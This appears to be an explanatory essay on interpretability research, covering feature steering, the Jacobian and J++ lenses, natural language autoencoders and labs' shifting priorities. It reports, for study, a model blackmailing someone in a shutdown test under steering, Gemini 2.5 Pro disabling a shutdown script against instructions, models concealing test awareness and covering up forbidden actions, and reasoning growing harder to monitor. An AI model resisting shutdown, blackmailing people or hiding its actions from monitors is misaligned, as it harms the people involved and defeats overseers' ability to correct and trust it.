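Steering often fails even when a feature seems to represent the right concept. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both activate on texts about green, directly promote words for green, and are in similar layers. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "green" to "red", but inhibiting the other has no effect.

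The two features have different effects because they feed into different later features. The one with no effect on the answer feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. The effective one feeds into features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green". This suggested that the first feature might affect the answer to a different question. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A feature's effect on behaviour therefore depends on what the prompt requires as well as on what the feature represents.

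The connections come from the virtual weights between features. The researchers weighted these by how the features activate together on real text, so that connections with little effect in practice rank low. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one. If the effective feature came in place $r$ out of $n$, the score was

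$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. The last column below converts the results to an average place in a group of five:

| Information about each feature | Score | Place out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| These texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| These texts and its downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
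| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding the downstream features produced a gain that Goel and colleagues call modest, and ten groups are too few to estimate how large it would be elsewhere. The task was also easier than the general problem, because each group was known to contain exactly one effective feature.

The researchers also applied the idea to a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to blackmail the person. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it. Only that one made the model blackmail the person when the researchers steered towards it.

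Here the circuit helps researchers choose a direction, which they then use to change behaviour. The same approach could in principle work for directions from probes, because one can calculate how any vector in the residual stream affects the features that read from the stream.

### Reading a layer by its later effects

Another way to combine the two kinds of analysis is to define directions by their effects later in the model. An older tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the last layer's activations into word scores. This relies on the assumption that every layer arranges information in the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces this assumption with a measurement.

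The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. A table of such effects is a Jacobian matrix. The researchers computed these matrices on 1,000 prompts that resembled ordinary training text, and took the average:

$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; s \le u}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$ of a prompt $p$, and $z_u$ is the last layer's stream at position $u$, which is either the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual final steps:

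$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for tokens, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

Suppose that a stream has two numbers and that $W_U$ reads the score for "Paris" from the first and for "Rome" from the second. If a middle layer stores Paris as (0, 1) and the later layers swap the numbers, the logit lens will wrongly return "Rome". The Jacobian includes the swap, so it gives the right word:

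$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averaging favours directions that are linked to a word across many prompts. A direction that raises the later score of "bug" by 1 on each of ten prompts has an average effect of 1. Another that raises it by 5 on one prompt and has no effect on the other nine has an average effect of only 0.5, even though it matters more on that one prompt. The lens is therefore better suited to showing what a model could say than what it uses on a particular input. Finding out what it uses still requires an intervention.

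The lens partly addresses the Apollo Research objection to studying a layer in isolation, because it derives its directions from the layers that follow. But it summarises those layers with one linear map, so it can't show which heads and MLPs produce an effect.

In one example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote only the numbers, but the lens returned words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in the middle layers. During tests for misaligned behaviour, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not mentioned being tested. Removing those representations sometimes revealed hidden bad behaviour, much as applying the steering vector had.

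The researchers call the set of activations that combine a few of these word directions the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare it to the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience, in which many separate processes share a small amount of information. They also predicted that if a model reasons with things it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted might change how it behaves without interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles when stopped and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody stopped it. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, which is stronger evidence that the model uses them than the readings alone.

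The lens only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens, although the researchers describe extensions to phrases, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. A small replication, *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT 2*, found that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The replication used 30 sequences at first and then 150, compared with 1,000 in the original, and GPT-2 is a far smaller model than Sonnet 4.5. This result is a reason to check the lens on each new model, but not to reject it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method is finding something significant, whether or not the comparison with a global workspace holds.

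In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every position in the text equal weight, though some positions contribute very noisy gradients. The new version sorts a layer's activations into clusters and fits a Jacobian to each:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c w_c\, J_{\ell,c}$$

The weights $w_c$ are learned and mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also calculates the effects with a different backward pass, taken from another variant called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it was more reliable than either earlier lens at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Because it is still a single matrix for each layer, researchers can use it wherever they used the original, but it still describes average effects rather than the route through the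 model on a given prompt.

### What laboratories now choose

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025. It now aims to solve problems that matter for developing artificial general intelligence safely, and wants results within about ten years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons for the change. Newer models behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how developers reward them. The team was also disappointed by progress on full reverse engineering, which it thinks remains far out of reach. Dictionary reconstructions still have large errors, and causal tests are hard to interpret when models repair themselves after an ablation. Many important behaviours now unfold over long conversations and tool use, where tracing a single output explains little.

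During the first half of 2024, the team measured its progress on sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from concrete tasks. The team now wants researchers to choose a task that would show real progress, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and to try the simplest methods first.

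Researchers can sometimes establish what would change a behaviour, and find a plausible reason for it, without identifying a circuit or direction inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been warned that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing the problems took priority. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

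Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

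A model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring activations directly is therefore more urgent. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model represented when it acted and what in its situation led it to act.

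A natural language autoencoder, a tool developed by Anthropic, consists of two language models, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not directly the truth of the descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such a tool can describe thoughts that the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced a description.

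These choices reflect how much effort each kind of evidence takes. To build a monitor, researchers need to show that a model holds some information and that they can read it reliably on new inputs. Geometry can often show this with little effort. Finding the cause of an incident requires evidence that the model used the information, and sometimes evidence of the steps it took, so circuits remain relevant even under the new priorities.

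### The case for the older aim

Cammarata's argument that neurons are the right units is also a reason to keep trying to understand whole networks. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. The recent audit of Qwen3-32B left only a few per cent unexplained, and Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

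Many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs may have acquired them one step at a time. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters. The neuron's final state looks like an arbitrary mixture, but the steps that led to it make sense. If this is common, AI agents could study a network's own neurons and circuits on a large scale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This shows that the older aim still attracts interest, but not that it will succeed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and describing neurons one by one falls far short of explaining what thousands of them do together.

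Others object to judging research by its immediate uses. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that planning for results within ten years discourages such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team allows for both views. It describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several and says only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* doubts that the two approaches can coexist. Interpretability tools take extra work but have to compete with methods that ignore the model's internals, so the research that continues may be whatever scores well, whether or not it improves understanding.

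None of the less laborious methods can show that a model contains no mechanism for some dangerous behaviour. A probe for deception can miss a kind of deception that was absent from its training examples, and a steering vector only tests the change that researchers thought to make. Nanda mentions ruling out deception as a traditional reason for trying to reverse engineer the whole model, and considers it too narrow a goal for the field. Current circuits can't rule out such a mechanism either, because they leave out part of the computation and usually cover one prompt or task. Nor would a collection of monitors for known problems rule it out, but a much more complete account of the model might.
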